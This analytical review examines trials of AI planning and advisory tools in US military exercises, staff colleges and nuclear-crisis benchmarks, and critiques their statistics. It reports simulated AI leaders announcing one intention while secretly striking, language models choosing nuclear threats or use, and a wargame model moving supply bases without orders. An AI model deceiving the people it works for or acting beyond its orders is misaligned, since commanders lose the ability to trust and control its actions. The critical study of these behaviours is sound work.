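In 2025 the US Air Force held three Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The team developing its Advanced Battle Management System, a project to connect air and space forces, brought companies to Las Vegas for two weeks at a time. The companies' programmers built planning tools alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft in combat. The sprints were meant to measure performance and help the Air Force work out what software it needed.

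At DASH 1, five teams of programmers built tools for deciding which actions, such as a strike, rescue or resupply, are possible, permissible and desirable when something appears on the battlefield. The official results, reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), show that people using the tools took one-seventh as long to decide, on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

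Only the seven-fold figure describes people using the software. The wording of Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, makes clear that the counts of problems and solutions compare the software with unaided people. But Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, a trade-press report, presents the doubling in problems as an increase in the number that humans could address. The software produced three times as many solutions, but it was tackling twice as many problems, so it produced only one and a half times as many solutions per problem.

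In DASH 1, the battle managers always worked without the tools first and with them second, on similar scenarios. They had therefore practised by the second run, and DASH 1 did not vary the order as RAID did. Practice alone is unlikely to have made them seven times faster, but it could account for part of the gain. It could also have hidden any loss of accuracy caused by the tools. Some participants said the tools made them more confident, but the release does not show whether they were also right more often.

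### DASH 2 and 300 options for each problem

DASH 2, held that summer, dealt with choosing the best available weapon system for a target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the AI tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as human teams, and were about as accurate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

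That is some 300 options per problem from each company. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for one problem and almost 17 hours for all the options one tool produced in an hour. The Department says that in one case 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to over 90 per cent. At those rates, a list of 300 would include 90 invalid options before the change and fewer than 30 after it.

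Nobody expects a commander to read all 300 options. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that the tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. The commander may look only at the top few, so the quality of the ranking matters far more than the length of the list. The published results do not show how often the highest-ranked options were valid, or how often a better one lay further down. Colonel John Ohlund, who took over the project from Cannon, defends working out many options because it keeps alternatives open if the situation changes. A bomber, for example, might approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and supporting aircraft.

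DASH 2 was also the 2025 test in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. In September, days after the official release, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told reporters that human staffs had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds. But the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that sent an infrared-guided weapon against a target in cloudy weather. The algorithm had overlooked a condition that ruins the plan, but it had not invented anything, despite the headline's reference to hallucinations.

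Claude's account does not necessarily contradict the official one. The machine's plans could be as accurate as the humans' and still fail often, if the humans' plans failed just as often. The Department's release gives no rate for the human teams, so readers cannot tell how good "on par" was. Claude blamed the short development time, in which programmers could not build in all the checks, and said a deployed system would need longer.

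Checking for subtle errors reduces the time the software saves. Breaking Defense calculates from Claude's figures that the software produced plans 400 times faster. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to make sure a plan suits the weather, the fuel and the weapons. Producing the software's plans and checking one would take just over five minutes, about a third of the human staff's time. Checking three would bring the total to more than 15 minutes, saving almost no time. If the human staff also checked its finished plans, the software would keep more of its lead, but it would still be far less than 400 times faster.

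Restricting what the software does is one way to keep checking manageable. Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for narrow uses in which operators already have a good sense of what the answer should look like. An experienced battle manager would probably notice the mistake with the infrared weapon and the cloud, but would be less likely to notice a similar one in an unfamiliar field.

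### DASH 3 and the 97 per cent

DASH 3 took place in September 2025, with participants from the United States, Canada and Britain. Six companies and an Air Force team provided tools for generating whole courses of action, such as a long-range strike or a plan to move aircraft whose base has come under attack. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

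This is the most striking published result in favour of planning software, but it compares the winner of a contest with typical human performance. Picking the best of several tools after a test makes that tool look better than it is, because luck has usually helped it win. Suppose seven tools each produce valid plans 80 per cent of the time. If each submits 20 plans, their scores will differ by chance, and the best score will be about 91 per cent on average, which overstates that tool's quality by 11 points.

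Selecting the best crew would raise the human score in the same way. If seven crews each had a 48 per cent chance of producing a valid plan and submitted 20 plans apiece, the best crew would score about 63 per cent on average. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew.

Luck could not plausibly explain the whole gap, because a tool that was really right only 48 per cent of the time would almost never score 97 per cent on a reasonable number of plans. An air force can also choose which tool to buy, so the best one's performance is relevant. But to find out how good that tool is, the Air Force would have to test it again on new problems, where its earlier luck would not count.

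The percentages also compare the software's plans with people's plans, so they do not show what crews achieved when they used the software. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some of the output amounted to "about 80% solutions" and gave her crew a good foundation to build on. Crews might have made excellent plans from this output, or they might have discarded sound plans and kept flawed ones.

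A lower share of valid plans may matter less than it seems, because a commander carries out only one. If a human crew offers three plans, each with a 48 per cent chance of being valid, and their faults are independent, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one is valid. The real chance would be lower if the same misunderstanding affected all three. The crew would also have to recognise a valid plan, since choosing at random would leave the chance of picking one at 48 per cent.

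Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most participants had trained for air operations, but some problems involved other kinds of warfare, such as protecting a drifting warship or investigating a strange electronic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also put the crews under heavy time pressure.

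The Air Force wants a system that connects air, space, sea, land and cyber operations. Ohlund wanted to push operators beyond their normal training with problems that he calls "the reality of the future fight" in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026). He also wanted them under stress, because real operators do not sit waiting calmly for a problem. The organisers used unclassified approximations of real data because approving new software for classified networks can take months, which would have kept companies out. The problems were new to both the software and the people.

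These are sensible reasons for a trial meant to find useful tools. But they make the 48 per cent a poor guide to what an experienced staff achieves on familiar work, where the software's lead might be much smaller. RAID's researchers chose not to add stress and seated their commanders in comfortable conference rooms. Neither experiment varied the pressure to see how much of the difference it caused.

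People are also worse at reviewing plans for unfamiliar problems. A battle manager who does not know how a jammer works may well write a bad plan for using one, but she will also struggle to spot a bad plan from the software. The software therefore has the most to offer in some of the situations where its users are least able to check it. Cropsey's narrow, familiar uses avoid this problem but may leave less room for improvement.

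The winning tool also had an advantage in using the data. People and software received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The company behind the winning tool had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its program could use them. According to Ohlund, the computer does not forget, while people often felt overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered what they had read.

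None of the published results includes a human crew working with clean, searchable tables. Such tables could have helped a crew, because some of the software's lead may have come from the tidied data and some from perfect recall. If a crew with these tables still produced valid plans only half the time, the software's lead would be due to its planning algorithm. If the crew's score rose to 80 per cent, the Air Force could get much of the benefit by giving crews better spreadsheets.

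The preparation also took time, which the figure of less than a minute excludes, much as the CADET researchers excluded data entry. An air force can reuse that preparation for many plans as long as the data stay the same, but it has to keep repeating the work in a war where weapons, units and orders change every day.

Weather, which had caused trouble at DASH 2, played a limited part in DASH 3. Henley explains that the simulation could not fully include it, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures and delays. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations there, but that does not show whether the tools would now avoid sending an infrared weapon into cloud.

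### What the Air Force has not published

Neither Henley's account nor the interview with Ohlund gives the number of plans behind the percentages. A score of 97 per cent could mean 29 plans out of 30, and the tool's true rate could then plausibly be as low as 83 per cent. A score of 970 out of 1,000 would leave much less doubt. Neither source identifies the graders or states whether they knew which plans came from software. CADET's judges did not know, yet the look of a plan may still have shifted their grades by a point.

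"Viable and tactically valid" is also a pass-or-fail standard. Two plans can both pass even if one loses twice as many aircraft or puts many more civilians at risk. CADET's judges graded plans on a scale, and RAID's commanders had to carry out their plans against an enemy who fought back. The published DASH 3 results include neither grades nor tests against an opponent, so they support a claim about how many plans met the standard but don't show whether the best available plan was any better.

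Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If it takes 19 minutes of a two-hour process, cutting it to one minute shortens the whole process by 15 per cent. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations, and that he expected them to become parts of a larger system.

In 2026 the Air Force continued the series with MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), an experiment that combined tools from the earlier events. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better cooperation between people and software, but gives no accuracy figures. In a later DASH event, a member of the Space Force led a crew that included Air Force battle managers (*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, Executive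 Gov). The researchers collected data on workload, and Elizabeth Frost, who led the event for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that well-designed software can free up an operator's mental resources.

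## Trials of language models in staff colleges and headquarters

Staff colleges, where mid-career officers learn to plan operations, have run trials of large language models. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to summarise, draft and answer questions on almost any subject. Users steer them with written instructions called prompts. The people who ran the trials usually also judged and reported them, so the controls are weaker than in the CADET and RAID experiments. However, the reports describe the work in more detail than the Air Force's releases do.

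### Two students against fourteen

Mission analysis is the stage of planning in which a staff works out what its orders require, what forces and limits it has, and what enemy and terrain it faces. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a trial of AI at this stage at the US Army Command and General Staff College (CGSC). It was written by Thad Weist, an instructor at the college, and Skyler Kepley, a student there. Fourteen students did the analysis with almost no AI. Two others used AI agents, language models with standing instructions and a library of reference documents. The agents ran on Vantage, Palantir's data platform for the Army, and used models equivalent to GPT-4.1.

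The 14 students took about five hours and the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents, or roughly 70 person-hours against four. Weist and Kepley rated the agents' briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the students', or 90 per cent without the slides that depend on maps and diagrams. They defined 100 per cent as an exact match with the students' briefing, so the scale measures resemblance and cannot show where the agents did better. However, they judged the agents' problem and mission statements clearer than the students'.

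The agents described obstacles and enemy positions accurately in words but could not draw them, and their intelligence section scored only 30 per cent. They also left out risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley blame on gaps in the instructions. Nobody tested afterwards how well either team understood the situation, although a commander would depend on that understanding once the plan began to go wrong.

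### The model as referee

After drafting a plan, a staff wargames it by playing out each friendly action, the enemy's reaction and the friendly response, while a referee judges the outcome. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, by Weist, Kepley and another student in Small Wars Journal, describes how a CGSC group used a model comparable to GPT-4.1 as the referee. When the prompt described every friendly action in detail, the results favoured friendly forces so consistently that the staff often had to correct them. A shorter prompt, with only the main effort and key tasks, produced results the staff found more realistic.

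In one turn, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five defending ones. In the model's result, the friendly force kept 75 per cent of its strength and the enemy 40 per cent. The officers thought this too optimistic until the model's explanation cited full air and artillery support, whose effects they had unconsciously discounted. When they reran the turn, friendly strength fell to 65 per cent with weak artillery, 70 with weak air support and 55 with both weak.

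This helped the staff by exposing a hidden assumption in their thinking. Weist and his colleagues also take it as proof that the model's logic was sound, but the reruns show only that losses rose when support fell. The correct figure might still have been 50 per cent. If each case was run only once, the gap between 65 and 70 could be due to chance. The officers also had only their sense of realism as evidence that the short prompt worked better, yet in this turn they decided that sense had misled them.

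In a larger CGSC wargame on 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 officers fought a Pacific campaign against an enemy of comparable strength. According to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026), they completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand finished one or two. The organisers call this a fivefold increase, but nine appears to be the total for both groups. If so, each group finished four or five turns, between two and five times as many as a team working by hand.

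The organisers knew that language models reason poorly about space and numbers, so they put a lettered and numbered grid on the map and supplied tables of missile hit probabilities. The officers still had to correct the model repeatedly. They raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated missile salvos, stopped it from moving supply bases without orders, and briefed it again whenever the conversation exceeded its context window. In the sixth turn, the model found a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed.

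The organisers also say that the AI groups found 40 per cent more risks and alternative developments than the others, and that senior observers thought these groups' plans comparable to those of an experienced headquarters. They do not explain who counted the risks or whether the observers knew which plans had involved AI. The AI groups played several times as many turns, so they found fewer risks per turn.

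The organisers equate the nine turns with 900 played by hand because, they say, the model ran hundreds of random trials within each turn. Yet the five components they list include probability tables but no simulator. A language model can write down a plausible average and spread without simulating anything, so the figure of 900 needs stronger evidence than the organisers provide.

In another CGSC exercise, 61 students acted as a division staff for two weeks, while one medical service officer with little experience of targeting used the model to play the corps headquarters above them. In Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), Weist reports that the model gave the officer intelligence updates, damage assessments and news of neighbouring divisions. Summaries averaged 20 pages, whereas in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three.

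Weist treats the extra length as depth, but warns that relying too heavily on such models could produce "voluminous but shallow products". By the third day the model was forecasting the enemy's movements five days ahead. Because it was also helping to write the enemy's story, even an accurate forecast would be weak evidence that it could predict a real opponent. This matters less for training, because an invented enemy only has to be plausible.

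### Where officers chose to use the tool

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language-model tool in four of its five planning exercises in 2024–25. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) studied surveys and the vendor's usage records. Students used the tool most during mission analysis, when a team is exploring a problem and gathering ideas, and less when developing and comparing courses of action. Students who kept using it in the later stages rated its answers more highly, perhaps because those who got poor answers had stopped using it.

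Students also used the tool more often when working outside their own specialities. One artillery officer was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. In the final exercise, staffs were larger, so many students could work in their own fields. Those who consulted the tool often found its output redundant, and many teams asked one another instead.

An artillery officer will probably spot a mistake about guns sooner than one about fuel. The students therefore used the tool most where they were least able to check its answers, a difficulty that also arose with the unfamiliar problems in DASH 3. Chapa and Cantu did not measure the quality of the plans, so their data show only where officers expected help. They recommend fixed checkpoints at which a team compares its work with the model's, because teams tend to stop consulting the tool when its use is optional.

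### Guessed travel times and a flawed first plan

The Army War College found more basic faults in Donovan, Scale AI's military planning system. The college used it in a week-long classified wargame in late May 2025. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that when planners asked how long a movement would take, Donovan guessed an answer from its data instead of calculating it. It could not reason reliably about maps, and it lost track of earlier work unless users managed its memory. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe the same three weaknesses in their account of the college's work with Army Northern Command staff. The funding for Donovan covered licences but no further development, so the faults remained.

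A game on 18 July 2025 showed how such a fault can affect users' judgement. Early in the game, one team asked Donovan, then running GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this half an hour later, but one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call this anchoring, in which an early suggestion continues to influence people after they have reason to abandon it. They believe the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

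Wilcox and Metcalf draw a stronger conclusion from an exercise on 1 July, in which Army strategists had to propose a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Donovan did not mention Taiwan, which they attribute to an inability to reason about situations without precedent. But Taiwan is a familiar topic in writing about China, and the students did not mention it either. The exercise shows that the model left out an important point when not asked about it, which is a useful warning but little evidence of what it could have done with a different question.

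### Weaknesses that other software could fix

Across these trials, the models helped most with text and with subjects their users did not know well. They were weakest with space, time and numbers. A language model learns from text, and a sentence that gives the wrong travel time can look just like a sentence that gives the right time.

If 60 vehicles, spaced 50 metres apart, drive 40 kilometres at 20 kilometres an hour, the first arrives after two hours and the last about nine minutes later. A model that calls a route-planning program can get this right every time. But if the road crosses a bridge that takes only one vehicle a minute, the last vehicle arrives after about three hours. The program will show this delay only if someone has entered the bridge's limit.

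It therefore makes sense to use other software for arithmetic, distances and map drawing, and a database to keep the record that the model loses. The grid and missile tables at CGSC were simple versions of this. *Neocentaur*, written by Army War College researchers and published by the Modern War Institute, argues for hybrid systems that join language models to symbolic AI, meaning programs that follow explicit rules, as CADET did. A model in such a system could still leave out Taiwan or overlook limits on resources unless another program checked for these errors. Nor would the system reduce a team's attachment to the first plan it sees.

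The Army's own planning system, COA-GPT, takes this modular approach. It combines a language model with extracts from military doctrine and turns a mission description, in text and images, into courses of action that a commander can revise. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks (2024) tested the system in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II against an expert human and programs that had learned by trial and error. According to the literature review in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026), it beat the programs and approached the human's performance. A game engine calculates movement and combat by fixed rules, so this result is weaker evidence about planning where the rules are unknown.

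In July 2026 the Army took COA-GPT to Fort Irwin, California, for its largest experimental exercise. Leaders can now direct the system by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. The Army Research Laboratory promises planning in seconds instead of hours or days in *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The article contains no results, and the laboratory published it on 24 July, five days before the exercise ended.

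The age of the models also limits the findings. The anchoring case involved GPT-4o, and the CGSC trials of mission analysis and refereeing used models like GPT-4.1. By autumn 2026 both were several generations old. Newer models may calculate and read maps better, but the reports do not show how much better, because none of the colleges repeated a task with a newer model.

### Why case reports cannot give the size of an effect

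A model found a fuel shortage that a staff had missed, and a bad suggestion still influenced one team after it had been refuted. These single cases show that both things can happen, but not how often. In the trials that compared staffs, only one or two teams used AI, and a talented team or a scenario that suited the software could account for much of their lead over staffs working by hand.

A proper estimate would take many more staffs. If grades varied as much as they did in the CADET test, researchers would need about 63 independently written plans in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one point out of ten. They would also need to assign staffs to the two groups at random and hide the origin of each plan from the graders. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* describes current experiments with AI in wargaming as "fragmented" and "weakly instrumented", with too little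 comparative evidence to guide purchases. The company has an interest in more trials, but its criticism applies to the published ones, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal.

### Models and officers on ten disguised battles

Doumanas and colleagues compared models with officers more directly. Six officers, from new lieutenants to colonels with over 32 years of service, and three models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) analysed ten battle scenarios. The researchers removed names, dates and places so that the models could not rely on history learned in training. They scored each answer against about 30 facts per battle, such as turning points, constraints and later consequences.

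The score, called F1, combines precision, the share of a participant's claims that were right, with recall, the share of the listed facts that the participant mentioned:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best officer, a captain, scored 0.893 and the best model, Claude, scored 0.874. The officers averaged about 0.87 and the three models about 0.85. Officers were better at judging terrain and what was practical, while Claude was better at tracing knock-on effects and setting out the arguments different specialists might make. The officers and models all predicted the right winner in all ten scenarios, so the predictions could not be used to distinguish good judgement from average judgement.

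The scores also deserve caution because each model analysed every scenario five times and the researchers scored only the fifth attempt. In one passage they say they chose it because it was the most complete and coherent. In another they say they had decided on it beforehand because earlier tests showed that later attempts were more stable. But every attempt began in a new session with no memory of the others, so there is no obvious reason for the fifth to be better than the first. If they chose it for its quality, the models had an advantage over the officers.

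The battles are also less historical than the paper suggests. The scenarios came from a company that sells miniature wargames, and they include a NATO–Warsaw Pact battle in Germany in 1977, which never happened. The scenario's designers had to invent the "facts" of that battle, and a model's failure to name it does not show that the disguise worked. The study is reasonable evidence that models from early 2025 could analyse a tidy written scenario about as thoroughly as officers. It did not test how well the models handle missing or false reports, which real headquarters spend much of their time dealing with.

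### Simulated crises and unstable advice

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested what models recommend when a crisis could turn nuclear. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 151 scenarios. In the 76 escalation scenarios, each model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order.

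The models almost never chose to use nuclear weapons, but they threatened to do so in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

These figures make the models look less consistent than they are, because five identical answers in a row is a strict test. A model that gives its most common answer 90 per cent of the time will give it five times in a row only 59 per cent of the time. The researchers also used a setting that lets answers vary at random. Less randomness would make the advice more consistent but no better, and the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often. A staff that asks only once won't see this variation, so the easiest precaution is to ask several times and treat disagreement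 as a warning.

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so they cannot say whether officers would have been more consistent or less willing to make threats. They cite an earlier wargame of a US-China crisis in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so differences between the scenarios may explain part of the increase.

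The games also tested how well the models assessed their situation. Gemini's analysis raised the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats concealed preparations for a real strike, but it predicted another threat. GPT-5.2 struck that turn. In Endsley's terms, Gemini's comprehension was sound but its projection of what would happen next was wrong. No humans played under the same rules, however, and every game produced a winner, most by knockout, which may itself have encouraged escalation.

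A headquarters differs from all these simulations in ways that could make the outcome better or worse. It has a commander with limited authority, legal advisers, incomplete intelligence and subordinates who can object. It also gives the model instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues advise testing each combined system separately because it may behave differently from the model alone.

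Small changes to those instructions can greatly change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt set winning as the goal and never mentioned civilians, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Most of the other models launched nearly every time in any language. Given this setup, the rates are weak evidence of what a model would advise in a real crisis.

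Touchent then added a sentence to the English prompt telling Claude to do all its reasoning in English, and the launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When the sentence specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent. The game, model and stakes were the same throughout. Two headquarters using the same model with different standing instructions could therefore receive opposite advice about the same situation, and neither would know unless they compared the advice.

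## How officers respond to machine advice in experiments and surveys

One player at the Army War College followed bad advice. To learn how often officers do this, or refuse good advice, researchers need many people, many decisions and a known right answer to each. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report such an experiment with future Army officers, which they describe as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

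### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or enemy, based on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with immediate feedback and no time limit, each cadet completed ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft. Cadets could still work out the right answer from the picture in the five easier rounds, but in the five harder ones they could not see one of the three features.

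After most answers, the cadet received a recommendation and could either switch or keep the first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong, which made eight combinations. In a ninth condition, the cadet received no advice and the first answer stood.

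Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022 for a nine-country study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). To match the cadets, they chose people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed a wrong recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, the estimates rose to 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The two groups failed to follow correct advice, which the researchers call algorithm aversion, at almost the same rate, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. They conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but just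 as reluctant to accept good advice.

### What the percentages count

The rise from 3.9 to 8.3 per cent comes almost entirely from a change of denominator rather than from the statistical adjustment. The 3.9 per cent is 20 errors in 516 trials. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 trials should have had AI advice, so the 516 seem to include both right and wrong advice. In roughly half of them, the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. Dividing the 20 errors by the remaining 258 trials gives 7.8 per cent, and the same calculation for the public gives 18.0 per cent, both very close to the adjusted figures.

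Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but they appear to have also kept trials in which it agreed. Excluding those would have removed about half of the 516 trials, because advice that is right half the time contradicts half of all answers to a question with two options.

The study counts people as following advice only if they switch their answer. This does little harm to the comparison of automation bias, but it undermines the aversion figure, because a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received right advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected the AI. The cadets' aversion figure of 44.4 per cent represents 229 such "rejections", and about 258 trials gave right advice. All 229 could be real refusals only if the cadets' first answers were wrong in nearly nine out of ten of those trials, yet they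 scored 77 per cent in practice.

A rough correction is possible if the advice was right exactly half the time and people's first answers were as accurate as during practice, when the public scored 52 per cent. Only the rows marked "reported" come directly from the study.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials (reported) | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong advice, first answer right | 199 | 414 |
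| Switched to the wrong answer (reported) | 20 | 143 |
| Share of right answers given up | 10% | 35% |
| Right advice, first answer wrong | 59 | 382 |
| Kept the wrong answer | 30 | 304 |
| Share of wrong answers kept | 51% | 80% |

On these estimates, the cadets did better than the public in both respects, and the two groups differed greatly despite their identical aversion figures. The estimates in the lower half of the table are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If 53 per cent of the cadets' advice had been right instead of 50, the share of wrong answers they kept would fall from 51 to about 29 per cent. The public's figures also imply that people followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, which is hard to believe and suggests that one of the assumptions is wrong. Kahn and colleagues could resolve these uncertainties by publishing separate counts for trials in which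 the AI disagreed with the first answer.

The study also gives inconsistent figures for how often people changed their answers at all. Its tables of descriptive statistics show 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, roughly half as much, and does not explain the difference. In both sets of figures, cadets switched much less often than the public.

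### Why the cadets may have done better

The cadets were much better at the task before anyone advised them. The public scored 52 per cent during practice on a two-way question, where guessing would average 50 per cent, so many of them were close to guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to that of an adviser with "extensive testing". People who cannot read the picture may also have been unable to tell that the advice was wrong, in which case their errors were not automation bias.

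Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the cadets' lead remained. But skill affects the number they measured in two opposite ways: skilled people are less likely to be talked out of a right answer, but they also start with more right answers to lose. These effects may partly cancel out, which would make practice scores seem not to matter even if they mattered a great deal. Comparing only people whose first answer was right would avoid this problem.

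Knowledge of AI is a less likely explanation than the study suggests. Cadets scored 0.41 on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the public, but people with higher scores were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The only factor that predicted errors was being a West Point cadet, and the cadets differed from the public in several ways. They all attended one American academy, volunteered by email in return for a very small amount of course credit, and expected to become officers. The public came from nine countries and answered three years earlier. Any of these differences could have affected how carefully people looked at the pictures.

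The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. By the figures in the text, the cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials with a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with one still in testing, while the public switched in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference to the cadets. A commander would want officers to behave this way, provided that the label describing the adviser's testing is true. In the experiment the label was uninformative, because advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as those described as still in testing.

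The advice in the experiment had no value on average, because it was right only half the time on a two-way question, which is no better than tossing a coin. By the formula given earlier for the gain from advice, a cadet who was right 77 per cent of the time would have done worse by following every recommendation and could safely have ignored them all. The experiment therefore favours people who stick to their first answer. It cannot show whether cadets would make good use of a system that was right 85 or 95 per cent of the time, and an army would be unlikely to buy one that was right only half the time.

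The experiment by Kahn and colleagues also did not test errors of omission, in which an officer who relies on a system to flag threats may miss one because no warning appears. Headquarters staff who watch a screen for yellow boxes are constantly exposed to this error. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure it, because people who received no advice had no chance to reconsider.

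Finally, the finding rests on only 20 errors across the whole group of cadets. Each cadet faced wrong AI advice in an easier round only about once on average. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the cadets' adjusted rate (4.4 to 12.1 per cent) does not overlap with the public's (15.0 to 21.3 per cent), so the groups probably do differ, though the cause is unclear.

### Knowledge of AI in nine countries

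The full survey by Horowitz and Kahn covered about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall with knowledge, because people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who know a little would overrate it, and those who know a lot would judge it about right. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject are overconfident about it.

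The results roughly fit that pattern. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The fall is estimated from a small part of the sample, because about three-quarters of respondents scored below 0.31 on the index. Only 25 of some 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

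Horowitz and Kahn, however, measured any change of answer, whether for better or worse. A fall from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that knowledgeable people resisted bad advice or refused good advice. The average respondent identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so calling the middle of the curve "bias" assumes that people had better judgement of their own to rely on.

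An appendix to the study addresses the question more directly. Among people with low practice scores who switched answers, it compares how many moved from wrong to right with how many moved from right to wrong. As background in AI increased, the share of switches to the right answer rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. This suggests people with more background were better at telling good advice from bad. But the comparison leaves out everyone who kept a wrong answer despite correct advice. Horowitz and Kahn also did not assign people to learn about AI, so education or general ability could explain the rise.

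Kahn and colleagues use the same curve to explain West Point, arguing that the cadets know enough to be on its downward side. The position of the peak depends on how one draws the curve. In the raw averages, switching was most common at an index of around 0.2. In the statistical model, which adjusts for other characteristics, the part that depends on the index x is

1.289x − 1.547x²

which is highest when x = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The cadets averaged 0.41. The later study weighted the index differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but taken at face value they put the average cadet at the very top of the curve, where switching should be most frequent. The cadets switched less than the public, so something other than their place on this curve probably accounts for it.

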